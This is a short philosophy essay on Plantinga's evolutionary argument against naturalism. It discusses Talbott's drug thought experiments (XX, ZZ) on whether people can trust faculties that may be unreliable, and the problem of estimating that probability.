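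The answer is different if the drug has distinctive symptoms. In Talbott's version, twenty scientists take XX, and each believes that only one of them has the gene for immunity. The others will see pink elephants and forget their chemistry. Helen sees no elephants and still seems to know her chemistry, while her colleagues seem to be behaving like elephant trainers. If we knew how the drug worked and that Helen saw no elephants, we would have excellent evidence that she was the immune one. Plantinga denies this because he thinks we can't trust her apparent memories. But we wouldn't need them, because we would have our own knowledge of the drug. Helen does need her apparent memories, and XX may have caused them. Plantinga therefore seems right that Helen lacks this evidence, but we can't show that by asking what we would believe about somebody else.

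The doubt also undermines itself. The man remembers taking XX and the figure of 95 per cent, and if he can't trust his memory, he can't trust these memories either. But if he therefore trusts his memory again, he has the same reason to doubt it, because he remembers taking XX. Plantinga admits that a healthy mind would go on assuming that it was reliable, and asks what else it could do. He claims only that a mind guided by the aim of truth alone would not assume this.

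The order in which people learn things matters too. In another of Talbott's examples, a man learns at the same time that everybody was exposed as a child to ZZ, a substance that makes people's faculties unreliable, and that all of them were cured. Plantinga agrees that this gives the man no reason for doubt, although he learns about the cure through the same faculties that ZZ would have ruined. He can accept the reassurance because he hasn't yet lost his trust in them. The regress therefore begins only when somebody already has a particular reason for doubt, and doesn't come from a general rule that people must check a faculty before relying on it. Such a rule would leave everyone in the position of the man who took XX.

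Plantinga uses the drug case to attack naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. *Conditional Probability and Defeat* (Merricks 2002) outlines his argument. Given naturalism and evolution, the probability that human faculties are reliable is either low or impossible to estimate. Plantinga concludes that anyone who accepts both has a reason to doubt all of her beliefs, including naturalism, and he knows of no way to remove that reason. The comparison with XX is weakest in how the probability could be estimated. Researchers could get the 95 per cent figure by testing people who had taken the drug, but nobody has a sample of species that evolved in worlds without a God to test for reliable faculties.
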